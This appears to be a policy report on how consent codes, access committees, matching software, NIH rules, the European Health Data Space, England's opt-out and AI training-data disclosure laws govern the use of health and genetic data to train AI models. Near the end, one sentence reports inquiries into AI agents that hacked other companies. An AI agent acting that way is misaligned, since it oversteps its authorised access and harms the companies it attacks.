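Access committees have disagreed about how to interpret consent forms that rule out "commercial use". Some refused companies, while others refused any applicant with a commercial purpose. DUO has a separate code for each reading, and GA4GH's comment on NCU, the code for the second, explains that a company may use the data for non-commercial research. But the matching table in GA4GH's *DUO*, the standard's online guide, puts companies and commercial purposes in one row and excludes both from NCU datasets. A company with a non-commercial project would therefore be eligible under the comment but not under the table.

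Somebody also has to translate each consent form into codes. In the Havasupai case, the nearest code for the written form is HMB, which would have allowed the schizophrenia research but not the migration research. A coder relying on what most donors had been told would have chosen DS with diabetes, which would have ruled out both. The codes would have revealed the disagreement earlier, but they could not have settled which reading was right.

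Most existing restrictions fit the DUO codes. In *Aligning NIH’s existing data use restrictions to the GA4GH DUO standard*, Lawson, Ghanaim and colleagues (2023) examined the restrictions on nearly 3,600 groups of participants in dbGaP, the genetic database of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They could express 93% fully in DUO and another 3% partly. Most of the 112 failures concerned research areas or loose groups of disorders, such as ageing, smoking or craniofacial conditions, rather than a single disease.

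The 93% figure is less impressive because GA4GH had built DUO partly from dbGaP's own vocabulary. The researchers also started from restrictions that institutions had already summarised for NIH. They measured how well one set of labels fits another, but did not check either set against the consent forms that participants read and signed.

### The matching rule

Software can compare a request with a coded dataset in four steps:

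1. Compare the purposes. The purpose of the request must be the same as the permitted purpose or fall within it. If it does not, refuse.
2. Check the limits on who may use the data, where, for how long and for what. If the request breaks any of them, refuse.
3. Check the conditions that the researcher has to meet, such as ethics approval or publication of results. If she does not meet or accept them, refuse.
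4. Otherwise, report a match.

In symbols, a request *r* matches a dataset *d* if purpose(*r*) ⊆ permitted(*d*) and *r* breaks none of *d*'s modifiers.

The first step works in one direction only. A lung cancer researcher may use a dataset coded for cancer, but someone who studies cancer in general may not use a dataset coded for lung cancer, because she might use it to study something else. Software therefore starts from the disease in the request and moves up the hierarchy, collecting datasets coded for that disease, for any broader disease group that includes it, for health research and for general research.

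In *Enhancing Data Use Ontology (DUO) for health-data sharing*, Pandit and Esteves rewrote the codes as explicit permissions, prohibitions and duties. They had to decide several questions that GA4GH had left open. For example, GA4GH explains how the hierarchy works for purposes but not for places, so they decided that a request to use a dataset across Europe should fail if the dataset is limited to Spain.

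### Three requests

Suppose a hospital holds genetic data from people with diabetes. It has coded the dataset DS (diabetes), NCU and IRB.

A university asks to study genes linked to type 2 diabetes. The request matches the dataset's permissions because type 2 diabetes is a kind of diabetes, the use is not commercial, and the university's ethics committee has approved the project.

A drug company then asks for the data to develop a type 2 diabetes test that it will sell. The purpose again falls within diabetes research, so the request passes the first step, but it fails the second because NCU rules out commercial use.

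Finally, a university laboratory wants to train a general-purpose model that other groups could adapt to any medical question, and perhaps to questions outside medicine. DUO has terms for requests involving biomedical research, genetic research, drug development, method development or research on a disease, among others. It has no term for training a model, so the laboratory has to pick the nearest one, and the result depends on its choice. The table assumes that none of the datasets has the NMDS code and that the laboratory meets all the other conditions.

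| How the laboratory describes the training | GRU dataset | HMB dataset | DS (diabetes) dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| General research | Match | No match | No match |
| Method development | Match | Match | Match |
| Diabetes research, as the model's first application | Match | Match | Match |

The middle row follows GA4GH's documented rule for the Data Use Oversight System (DUOS), the best-known matching software. DUOS matches requests for method development to every dataset without the NMDS code, even those limited to one disease. The four-step rule would exclude the diabetes dataset because developing a general method is not diabetes research.

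All three descriptions are defensible. "General research" seems the most honest, since the laboratory wants a model with no fixed purpose, but it gives access to the fewest datasets, so the laboratory has an incentive to choose another.

Adding NMDS doesn't fully solve the problem. The code's definition excludes all algorithm development, but DUOS still allows researchers to develop methods for the disease that the dataset covers. A laboratory requesting a diabetes dataset would therefore pass in DUOS if it described its model as a method for diabetes research, even though the definition excludes that use.

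Other modifiers limit data to an approved user, project or institution, but GA4GH does not define whether a limit on the data also covers the weights of a model trained on them. It is also unclear whether the weights expire when a 24-month time limit does, or whether a researcher who must return "derived/enriched data" to the archive has to hand over the model. Open Brain Consent's *DUO (Data Use Ontology) Annotation*, a guide to coding consent forms for brain imaging, points out that DUO has no code for forbidding users to re-identify participants, which all of the project's forms do.

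GA4GH kept the vocabulary small because a code for every possible condition would make it unmanageable. It warns that it has not validated DUO as a tool for complying with any law, and that custodians remain responsible for their decisions. A short list of codes works well when most requests are for familiar types of study, but badly for uses that the people who wrote it didn't anticipate.

### Testing the software against a committee

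The Broad Institute, a genomics research centre in Massachusetts, built DUOS to help its access committee. Cabili, Lawson and colleagues tested it in *Empirical validation of an automated approach to data use oversight* (2021). They were able to express 118 of 123 consent restrictions (96%) and all 52 research proposals in DUO codes. They then compared the software's decisions with those the committee had reached by hand, and the two agreed in every case. *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management* (Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues, 2022) gives the number of requests compared as 51.

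This is good evidence that the software applies the rule correctly to ordinary requests, but the test was small. If DUOS disagreed with the committee on one request in 20, it would still have about a 7% chance of agreeing on all 51. The overall rate also does not separate approvals from refusals, so a program that approved everything would score well against a committee that seldom refused. People had already done much of the difficult work by turning forms and proposals into codes, and the test did not check whether two people would code "train a general-purpose model" the same way.

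Besides deciding whether the purpose fits, a committee checks whether the researcher is qualified and whether the project has its other approvals, according to Rahimzadeh and colleagues. They would have people handle unusual cases, such as applicants with no institutional affiliation or projects that might harm a community. When they wrote, DUOS only suggested a decision to the committee.

Committee members seem to want people to stay involved in reviews. In *A qualitative interview study to determine barriers and facilitators*, every member interviewed rejected full automation, although some liked the prospect of faster and more consistent reviews. In a survey reported in *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, 86% of respondents saw better record-keeping as a benefit of using software, and 63% expected it to save time.

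Lawson, Ghanaim and colleagues nevertheless plan to automate decisions gradually, starting with GRU datasets because these have the fewest restrictions. This makes sense for ordinary studies, but GRU datasets are also the ones whose terms a general-purpose model would meet however the laboratory described it. Software could therefore approve the training before any committee member asked what the model was for.

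### Permissions in pooled data

When researchers combine datasets, a use of the whole pool has to be acceptable for every dataset in it. The uses permitted for the pool are therefore the intersection of the uses permitted for its parts:

permitted(pool) = permitted(A) ∩ permitted(B) ∩ permitted(C) ∩ …

Conditions, by contrast, accumulate when datasets are combined. If one dataset requires ethics approval and another requires publication, a project that uses both must get ethics approval and publish its results.

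Suppose a laboratory adds five datasets to a pool, one at a time:

| Dataset | Participants | Codes | What the pool permits once this dataset is in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40,000 | GRU | Any research |
| B | 30,000 | HMB | Health research, but not ancestry |
| C | 15,000 | HMB, NCU | Non-commercial health research |
| D | 10,000 | DS (cancer), IRB | Non-commercial cancer research with ethics approval |
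| E | 5,000 | DS (diabetes), TS (24 months) | Non-commercial research on cancer and diabetes together, with ethics approval, for 24 months |

Dataset E contributes only 5% of the participants but rules out almost every use of the full pool. The pool could support a study of why people with diabetes get certain cancers more often, but not a study of either disease alone. Without D and E, the laboratory could use 85,000 participants' data for any non-commercial health research. If it wanted to train a general-purpose model, it could use only the data from the 40,000 people in A if it described the training as general research, but DUOS's rule would let it use all five datasets if it described the same training as method development.

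About 1,400 of dbGaP's consent groups are coded GRU, 800 HMB and 1,300 DS. Before any modifiers are applied, a model for general research could use the GRU groups, which are about two fifths of the groups. A model for health research could also use the HMB groups, bringing its share to about three fifths. These are shares of groups rather than of people, so the share of data could be quite different.

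An analyst can keep the five datasets in separate files and combine them differently for each project, but a developer who has trained one model on all five can't separate them in the weights. The calculation is therefore most useful before training, and a developer whose data-use register included each dataset's codes could automate it.

### Brain foundation models

Brain foundation models learn from recordings of brain activity, such as electroencephalography (EEG), which uses electrodes on the scalp, and functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). During training, the model predicts a short hidden stretch of a recording from what came before and after. Nobody has to label the recordings, which lets developers pool data on a large scale from many hospitals, devices and studies. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) describes where the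 data come from.

A conventional program for detecting epilepsy might be trained on about 80 hours of EEG. BrainWave was trained on more than 40,000 hours of recordings from the scalp and from inside the skull, and BrainLM on 6,700 hours of fMRI. Brain data has no equivalent of the open web, so developers rely mainly on public archives of clinical and research recordings, many of them government-funded. Several leading models were trained on a collection at Temple University Hospital in Philadelphia, which holds recordings of more than 14,000 patients from the early 2000s. Another model, BrainIAC, was developed using scans of more than 1,700 people from a long-running study of Alzheimer's disease.

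The resulting models can do tasks that the original studies did not address. BrainWave needed only five examples to learn to detect early Alzheimer's disease. A start-up is testing a model in intensive care units at the Cleveland Clinic, and the company Muse has built one into headbands that people buy to monitor their sleep. Some developers also add recordings from commercial devices to medical recordings, so a single model can be trained on data that hospitals, universities and companies collected under different rules.

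Whether these uses break the original terms depends on each dataset. Open Brain Consent codes one of its forms GRU because the form states that future projects may be unrelated to the study volunteers are joining. Someone who signed it agreed to a very wide range of research, though she may not have expected her data to be used for a sleep headband. If the terms of the Alzheimer's study had limited its scans to Alzheimer's research, the intersection rule would have limited any model trained on them in the same way. Much of this reuse may be lawful in the United States anyway, because the public archives hold data without identifiers.

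An open archive also has no access committee to compare a developer's purpose with the dataset's terms. A code on a public dataset, like an opt-out signal on a web page, works only if the developer's software checks for it and the developer acts on it. Grech and Pace (2026), in *Rethinking scale in AI-driven genomic medicine*, observe that the original consent for clinical DNA sequencing rarely anticipated model training. They recommend that biobanks control the export of models as well as data.

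### NIH's rules on generative models

NIH restricts the sharing of generative AI models trained on human genomic data from its controlled-access archives, which researchers can use only after a committee approves their request. Researchers already had to sign an agreement not to share the data, or anything derived from them, with people outside the approved project. On 28 March 2025, in *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*, NIH announced that it considers a generative model trained on the data, including its weights, to be one of these derivatives because the model might disclose the data.

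Suppose a university team trains a model on DNA sequences from dbGaP:

- The team may train the model if NIH has approved that use of the data.
- It may share the model only with collaborators whom NIH has also approved to use the data.
- It may not publish the weights.
- It must delete the model when the project closes, though it may apply to renew the project and go on using the model.
- It may not paste the data into a public chatbot, whether or not it trains anything.

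The notice settles some of the questions that DUO leaves open. The limits on users and projects apply to the model's weights, as do the terms for the end of the project. When the team pools datasets, the strictest terms apply. As the notice is worded, a model trained on 99 open datasets and one from a controlled NIH archive is still a derivative of the controlled data, so the team could not publish it.

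The rule makes published results harder to check, because other researchers cannot run the model unless NIH approves them too, and nobody can run it after the team has deleted the weights. NIH also applies the rule to every generative model trained on these data, whether or not anyone could extract a participant's data from it. That is a reasonable precaution while there is no agreed test for such leaks, but it treats a model that has memorised nothing the same as one that can reproduce a participant's genome. The notice names only generative models, so it is unclear whether the rule covers a conventional program that sorts genetic variants into harmful and harmless.

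NIH presented these limits as temporary, until it could issue fuller guidance. In its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), published on 30 May, NIH asked how developers could prevent leaks without holding back innovation. It took responses until 16 July. In December 2025 NIH proposed a broader policy on which data from human participants need controlled access, along with a simpler version of its genomic rules. It took comments until 18 March 2026.

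According to a summary by CITI Program, which trains researchers in ethics and compliance, the proposed list includes genomic data, personal health data and images of the face or head. The last category would apparently cover many of the brain scans that archives now share openly. Institutions could keep sharing them openly only if participants' consent allowed it and the risk was very low, or if the law required it.

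## Permits and opt-outs instead of consent: the European Health Data Space and England

Genetic archives rely on the consent form that came with each dataset, whereas the European Health Data Space (EHDS) relies on a legal duty to share. From 2029, hospitals, companies and researchers in the European Union will have to supply health data for any project with an access permit, which is a public authority's permission to use particular data for a stated purpose. Patients will be able to opt out, but nobody will ask for their consent first. England already has a national opt-out, and opt-outs have jumped when people distrusted a project.

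*Regulation (EU) 2025/327 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) sets out the European rules and has been in force since 26 March 2025. Its rules on secondary use apply from 26 March 2029 for most data, and from 26 March 2031 for genetic and other molecular data, clinical trials, research cohorts, and data on social and environmental influences on health. No permit exists yet, so the procedure is untested.

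The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions on the European Health Data Space* (updated March 2026) gives the same dates. It also mentions that the Digital Omnibus, a proposal to simplify the EU's digital laws, would repeal or revise two laws that the regulation refers to, so some cross-references may have to change.

### Who must supply data, and for what

The duty falls on "health data holders", which include hospitals, care homes, makers of health products and wellness apps, research institutes, biobanks and disease registries. Individual researchers and firms with fewer than ten staff and a turnover of no more than €2 million are exempt, unless their country decides otherwise. The duty covers existing electronic data, however old. It does not cover blood or tissue, and an applicant cannot use it to demand new tests on stored samples.

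The regulation allows six kinds of purpose:

- protecting public health
- policymaking and regulation
- official statistics
- teaching in health and care
- scientific research on health or care, including product development and the training, testing and evaluation of algorithms
- improving patients' treatment by using other people's data

Only public bodies, or contractors working for them, can get data for the first three. Anyone may apply for the others.

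The regulation also bans using the data to make decisions that harm people, to deny them jobs, insurance or credit, to advertise, or to develop harmful products such as tobacco or weapons. The ban covers decisions about groups as well as individuals, so an insurer could not use the data to raise premiums for everyone with a certain illness. By contrast, UK Biobank interprets its promise about insurers as protecting only individuals' information.

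### One AI company's request

Suppose a company in Vienna wants to train a model that predicts which people with diabetes will develop kidney disease. It needs hospital records from Austria and Spain.

The company finds the datasets in an EU-wide catalogue and sends one application, which goes to each country's health data access body, the public authority that issues permits. The company must name the people who will use the data, choose a purpose from the legal list, and explain the intended use and expected benefit in detail. If it wants pseudonymised records, it must show that anonymous data would not be enough. It also needs its own legal basis under the GDPR.

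A company that trains AI for healthcare may apply for a permit even if it seeks profit, because the European Commission counts such companies as researchers. A company established outside the EU may apply only if the Commission has recognised that its country gives European applicants similar access or, from 2035, if that country has joined the EU's network for sharing health data.

Each access body checks that the purpose is on the list of permitted purposes, that the company needs all the data it has requested, and that its staff and safeguards are good enough. The bodies have three months to decide, or six if they need an extension. Austria's body could approve an application that Spain's rejects, although one body may recognise the other's permit.

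The permit fixes the purpose by describing in detail what the data are for. It also lists the datasets, the authorised people, the end date and any special conditions. The hospitals then have up to three months to hand over the records, and the access body normally has two more months to make them available. Under the standard deadlines, the company could wait eight months from a complete application, or 14 if both the access body and the hospitals get extensions.

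The company trains its model in a secure data environment. The access body must check downloads so that only non-personal data leave it, a check that UK Biobank's platform lacked. But the rules on downloads don't mention trained models, so the access body will have to decide whether the weights could reveal a patient's record. The company must publish its results within 18 months of finishing.

A permit lasts as long as the purpose requires, up to ten years, and the access body can extend it once by up to ten more. The table shows which later steps would need another decision.

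| What the company does next | Does it need a new decision? |
|---|---|
| Retrains the kidney model on the same records before the permit ends | No |
| Uses the same records to train a model for heart failure | Yes, an amended or new permit |
| Asks for the following year's records | Yes, a new permit, because only public bodies can get regular updates under an existing one |
| Needs the records after the permit ends | Yes, an extension, available once |
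| Adapts the finished kidney model to heart failure, using other data | Probably not, unless the permit restricts the model |

The last row is the most important for AI. The permit governs the processing of health data, so once an access body has accepted that the weights contain no personal data, the company can apparently adapt or sell the model without further permission. An access body could use the permit's special conditions to limit what the company does with the model, but it does not have to.

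A request to train a general medical model would be harder to judge. The regulation's recitals count the training of algorithms that "could be used in healthcare" as research, and that describes almost any capable language model. The requirement to show that the data are necessary may be a bigger obstacle. A company can explain which records it needs to predict kidney disease, but it would have to argue that it needs nearly all of them to build a model that answers any medical question.

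The penalties are much heavier than UK Biobank's. Using data outside the terms of a permit can bring a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum doubles for using data for a banned purpose, trying to identify patients or taking personal data out of the secure environment. An access body can also bar the offender from using data for up to five years.

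### What access bodies must publish

Access bodies must publish applications for data access soon after they arrive, and every permit or refusal, with reasons, within 30 working days. They must also publish who has access to which datasets and why, the legal basis, the results of finished projects and any action against users who break the rules. Every two years they report totals, including the number of AI applications and other digital health products developed using the data.

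This amounts to a data-use register required by law. It goes well beyond the minimum fields of the British standard, which leave out the legal basis and results. Publishing applications before the decision also lets critics object in time, which GPs' representatives could not do with Foresight. However, the permit procedure sets no period for public comment.

### The limits of the European opt-out

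Anyone may opt out at any time without giving a reason, and may later reverse the choice, but the opt-out affects only permits approved afterwards. If an access body issues the Vienna company's permit on 1 June and a patient opts out on 11 June, her records stay in the project. The European Commission explains that removing them would change the results and make the analysis impossible to check. This is a good reason for a two-year study, but under a ten-year permit with a ten-year extension, her records could apparently stay in use for two decades after she objected.

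The opt-out also does not apply if nobody can find the person in the dataset. A registry may hold only coded records that it cannot match to the list of people who have opted out. It then passes on all the records, and the access body removes those of people it can identify as having opted out. If the access body can't identify a patient either, her data go to the researchers. Honouring every opt-out would require collecting more identifying details about everyone, which would be bad for privacy. But a patient who has opted out would probably be surprised to learn that researchers can still receive her data because her record is coded.

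Countries may also let public bodies, and others carrying out public health tasks for them, use the records of people who have opted out. These users may do so only for public health, policymaking, statistics or important research in the public interest, and only if they can't get the data in time by other means. The Vienna company could not use this exception for its own product.

According to *D8.1 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on implementing opt-out* (Misek, Bencze and colleagues, 2026), a non-binding guide by experts from several countries, an opt-out made in one country doesn't automatically apply in another. An Austrian who has opted out at home and then has an operation in Spain may have to opt out there too. Each country also decides how detailed the choice is. One could let patients refuse only certain uses, while another could make them accept or refuse all uses together.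 A patient in the second country who objects only to companies using their data would have to withdraw it from public research as well.

### Permits and existing biobank consents

Biobanks have to supply data under the EHDS, but many of their donors signed consent forms with conditions. Grech and Pace describe two conflicts. If a donor gave broad consent to a biobank and later opts out of the EHDS, it is unclear whether the biobank can keep using her data under the original consent. Another donor may never opt out, but may have signed a form that rules out commercial research or transfers abroad.

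The second conflict is more serious, because the donor has already said no and may see no reason to say it again. Grech and Pace argue that access bodies must read and enforce the terms of the original consent, but the regulation's permit criteria do not mention those terms. The regulation also stops countries from requiring consent for secondary use as a general rule, though they may add stricter safeguards for genetic and other molecular data and for data from biobanks and wellness apps. *From Donor to Discovery and Diagnosis*, a review of biobanking guidelines, interprets these safeguards as including consent requirements for especially sensitive data, such as genetic data. Whether a company can use the second donor's data may therefore depend on her country.

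Grech and Pace suggest recording such conditions in machine-readable form, for example with DUO codes. That would help access bodies apply a "non-commercial" condition consistently, if the law lets them apply it. The secure environment would not help with this, because it controls where the analysis happens and what leaves the environment but does not check whether the donor agreed to the analysis.

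Old collections are the hardest case because biobanks cannot ask every donor again. New biobanks have less reason to rely on vague consent. *Rethinking broad consent in the age of genomic AI*, a paper about Hungary, argues that European law allows it only for purposes that researchers cannot yet foresee. A biobank recruiting donors in 2026 can foresee that companies will apply for its data from 2029, so its consent forms should mention this.

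Researchers may also need many approvals. A project that links cancer biobanks, hospital records and genetic data to develop AI across several countries might need permits, ethics approvals, a biobank committee's agreement, a check of the consent forms, and reviews of privacy, commercial use and foreign transfers. Grech and Pace accept that each step may be justified but warn that together they could make valuable research slow and expensive. They want countries to recognise each other's permits and ethics approvals, which seems more realistic than expecting them all to interpret the rules the same way.

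### England's national data opt-out

England's national data opt-out, introduced in 2018, lets patients stop the health service from using their confidential information for research and planning. It does not affect their own care, and it does not cover studies they have agreed to join, uses that the law requires, or data that NHS England considers anonymous. The last exception covers most of the releases in NHS England's register. The opt-out did not apply to Foresight's Covid data either. Patients have to make a separate request to their GP practice to stop their records from leaving it for research and planning.

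The opt-out resulted from the failure of an earlier programme, care.data. Announced in 2013, it would have copied GP records into a central NHS England database. NHS England sent leaflets to households, but they did not name the programme, and many people said they had never received one. NHS England paused the programme in 2014 and closed it in 2016, by which time more than a million people had objected and a review had proposed a simpler opt-out.

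In 2021 the government tried again with General Practice Data for Planning and Research, and gave patients only a few weeks to object before collection was due to begin. After protests from doctors and campaigners, it postponed the plan indefinitely.

The latest dispute is about Palantir, an American data company that also works for armies and intelligence agencies. It supplies the Federated Data Platform, software that connects information held by different parts of the health service. The health innovation minister, James Frith, told a parliamentary committee in a letter of 21 August that mistrust of Palantir could make people less willing to share their data and was reducing health professionals' support for the platform, as reported in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt* (Stanciuc, 2026).

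| Event | Recorded reaction |
|---|---|
| care.data, 2013–16 | More than a million objections |
| GP data plan, 2021 | Opt-out rate rose from below 1% to above 5%, according to Frith |
| Announcement of the Federated Data Platform, 2023 | About 20,000 opt-outs |
| Dispute over Palantir, 2026 | About 60,000 opt-outs in four months |

Frith's starting figure for 2021 looks too low, because the health service had carried over the objections to care.data, which alone came to about 2% of the population. Even a rise from 2% to 5% would add about 1.7 million people, nearly 30 times the 60,000 (about 0.1% of England's population) in the recent dispute.

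Frith attributes the recent rise in opt-outs to media interest rather than to anything the programme did. But people may have learned from the coverage about a contract they would have disliked anyway. The low number of opt-outs before the coverage is therefore weak evidence that patients approved.

The opt-out is also a poor way to protest against Palantir. It removes the records of people who opt out from some medical research that has nothing to do with the company, but hospitals can still use Palantir's platform to treat them. People use the opt-out because they have no other way to object within the system.

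### Complete data or individual control

The best argument for permits is that they produce more complete data. Even a low overall opt-out rate can distort research if some groups opt out more than others. Suppose 5% of a population opts out, but 20% of people with HIV do. Researchers would have data on 80% of the people with HIV and 95% of the population, and would underestimate how common HIV is by about 16%. A system that required active consent would probably lose far more people.

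*Developing a Data Trust Model (Not Only) for Sleep Research*, a survey study, argues against bypassing patients' consent because patients are mostly willing to share their data. In its view, the real obstacle is the lack of a simple procedure that fits into routine care. The high sign-up rate at the German rheumatology clinic partly supports this. But asking patients seems feasible only for new data at a well-staffed clinic, not for decades of records from a whole country.

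The second argument is that a public authority is better placed than a patient to judge a project. It can ask why a company needs certain records, refuse access, and impose fines, none of which patients can do by clicking through a consent form. But the quality of these judgements will depend on the access bodies' staff and independence, and the purposes on the European list are broad. NHS England's advisers could reject a project because Covid was not central to it, while an access body that has to decide whether a model might benefit healthcare will have fewer clear grounds for refusing.

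In return, patients give up most of their say over individual projects. *The European Health Data Space*, a paper on citizens' rights, examines the popular claim that the regulation will give people control of their health data. It finds apparent support in the rules on medical care, such as the right to see one's own records. For secondary use, many patients may get only a single yes or no. The European Patients' Forum (2026) wants patients to have a collective say instead, through properly funded advisory boards with paid members. Such boards could judge purposes that an individual would never hear about, but they would not protect someone who disagrees with the majority.

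Permits seem better than repeated consent requests for governing very large collections of health records, provided that opt-outs work as people expect. At present they often don't, either in England or in the European design. Access bodies could reduce this problem before 2029 by telling patients plainly that an opt-out will not stop existing projects, may miss coded records and may not apply abroad. Patients who first learn about these limits from a newspaper may well react as they did in England in 2021.

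## What AI developers record and disclose about training data

From 2029, European authorities will have to publish every permit to use health data. The EU's AI Act already requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model (roughly, a foundation model) to publish a summary of the content used to train it. California has a similar law, AB 2013. Neither law requires developers to ask anyone's permission before training.

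### The European training summary

Article 53 of the AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" public summary of training content on an official form. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form and instructions for filling it in.

| Part of the form | What the provider must give |
|---|---|
| Model | Its name, its provider, the date it went on the EU market and any model it was built from |
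| Size | One of three ranges for each kind of data |
| Public datasets | The names of large ones and a general description of the rest |
| Licensed datasets | Whether there are any, and whether they contain text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are already publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Crawled web data | The crawler's name and behaviour, the collection period, the types of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
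| User data | Whether the provider used any, and from which of its products |
| Synthetic data, made by other AI models | The names of models on the market, and information about any others |
| Other sources | A description, for example of scanned books |
| Processing | How the provider respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content |

The thresholds leave a lot out. A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public datasets of that kind used in training, so a developer that trains on 10 trillion tokens of text from public datasets does not have to name one with 290 billion tokens. The top size range for text starts at 10 trillion tokens, so models trained on 11 trillion and 100 trillion tokens fall in the same range. Open Future, a European think tank that had proposed exact figures, complains in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission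 reduced the level of detail.

To protect trade secrets, the Commission does not require providers to list individual works or give the proportions of the training data mixture. It recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they used a website that is not on the published list.

Providers must publish the summary by the day the model goes on the EU market. If they train it further, they must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data make a significant difference. A company that modifies another company's model has to describe only the data it added. The summary doesn't have to cover material used only to answer a question, such as a web page found by a search, unless the model is trained on it.

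The AI Act also requires providers to keep technical documentation that covers where the training data came from and how they selected it. This documentation is closer to a provenance record, but providers show it to regulators on request and don't have to publish it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 both follow the form. Each is a few pages long.

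| Field | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Date of summary | 2 September 2026 | 23 July 2026 |
| Size | More than 10 trillion tokens of text, 1 billion images, and 1 million hours each of audio and video | More than 10 trillion tokens of text and 1 billion images |
| Named public datasets | Common Crawl | Common Crawl |
| Commercially licensed data | "Other" | Yes |
| Websites crawled | Types of site | Types of site, and endings such as .com and .org |
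| Crawling period | March 2013 to May 2026 | March 2024 to July 2026 |
| User data | From products such as ChatGPT and Codex | Chats and coding sessions, if users allow it or send feedback |
| Models that made synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, plus unnamed models | Kinds of model, without names |

The most informative disclosures concern data that outsiders could not have found. OpenAI says it paid professionals to create examples of office work. Anthropic says some of its training data came from physical texts it had acquired, and that it may use data from its employees' conversations with unreleased models.

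Neither company lists the websites it crawled, although the form clearly calls for a list of domain names, such as "example.com", and suggests supplying it as a downloadable file. The Commission's notice is less clear, because it also describes the list as a summary "in a summarised narrative form", and developers may be relying on those words.

OpenAI answers the licensing question with "Other", which is not an option on the Commission's form. It explains that its partnerships may include the right to display partners' content as well as access to archives, so a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI paid anyone specifically for training data.

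OpenAI gives March 2013 as the start of its crawling period, but the company was founded in December 2015 and announced its crawler, GPTBot, in August 2023. Someone else presumably collected the earliest pages, in which case OpenAI's assurance that GPTBot respects websites' instructions does not cover them.

The woman who posted about her diabetes medicine might want to know whether either company trained on her forum. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation, publishes dated copies of a large part of the web, with an index of the pages in each. If the developers had named the copies they used, she could check whether those copies included the forum, though not whether her post survived the filtering. They did not name the copies or list the domains they crawled themselves, so she cannot check either source. A list of domains would probably have included a busy forum, because the form ranks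 sites by how much of their content the developer collected.

### Grades and enforcement

For most of the first year, the largest developers did not publish summaries of their training content. OpenAI and Google put brief descriptions of their data in the documents released with new models, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for summaries in January 2026 and found four, plus a similar document from Microsoft, but none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

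The researchers scored the five documents on 242 criteria, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each and weighting it by importance. They averaged the results into one score for transparency and another for usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights. The document for Apertus, a family of open models from Switzerland, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 scored 33% and 25%. In answer to one question about web data, Microsoft wrote that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

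Larger developers began to publish as enforcement approached. OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 is dated 29 July 2026, four days before the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules. The AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin laboratory behind the scoring method, reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Some summaries were hard to find. The laboratory's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries, with another 46 models judged to lack one. GPT-6 Astra got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5 got C and D+.

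These grades are the researchers' own and have no legal force. The method treats optional fields as compulsory, so a developer that meets only the legal minimum loses points. It also favours developers with less to disclose. Bria, which reports training only on licensed images, got an A for usefulness partly because few of the questions applied to it. The researchers have no access to the training data, so they can grade only what a company wrote. Still, the missing domain names are a clear omission regardless of the scoring.

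The Commission can now evaluate models and restrict their access to the European market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). An incomplete training-data summary can lead to a fine of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 and opened a complaint tool (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests went to more than 30 companies (*More than 30 AI companies were covered*). The technology commissioner told Euractiv that the questions covered copyright as well as security (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

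A request for information is an early step and does not imply a breach. The better-known European inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic are instead about AI agents that hacked other companies, according to *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026). The AI Office will not check whether a developer used a particular book or website, so even strict enforcement would leave many questions about individual sources unanswered.

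### California's AB 2013

California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI offered to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets on their websites, covering twelve topics:

- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the datasets serve the system's intended purpose
- the number of data points
- the types of data points
- whether the data are protected by copyright, trademark or patent
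- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- whether they include personal information
- whether they include aggregate information about consumers
- how the developer cleaned or processed them, and why
- when the data were collected, and whether collection continues
- when the developer first used them
- whether the developer used synthetic data

California requires developers to give two answers that would interest patients, one about purpose and one about personal information. The European form has no separate field for either. But the answer on personal information would be "yes" for almost any large collection of web pages, and a developer can describe a chatbot's purpose in a sentence that fits every dataset.

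xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law on 29 December 2025. It called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that datasets are valuable because they are not public, according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). It also claims that the law violates its freedom of speech by forcing it to publish information. On 4 March 2026, District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Claims Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) gives his reason, that xAI had not yet shown it was likely to win.

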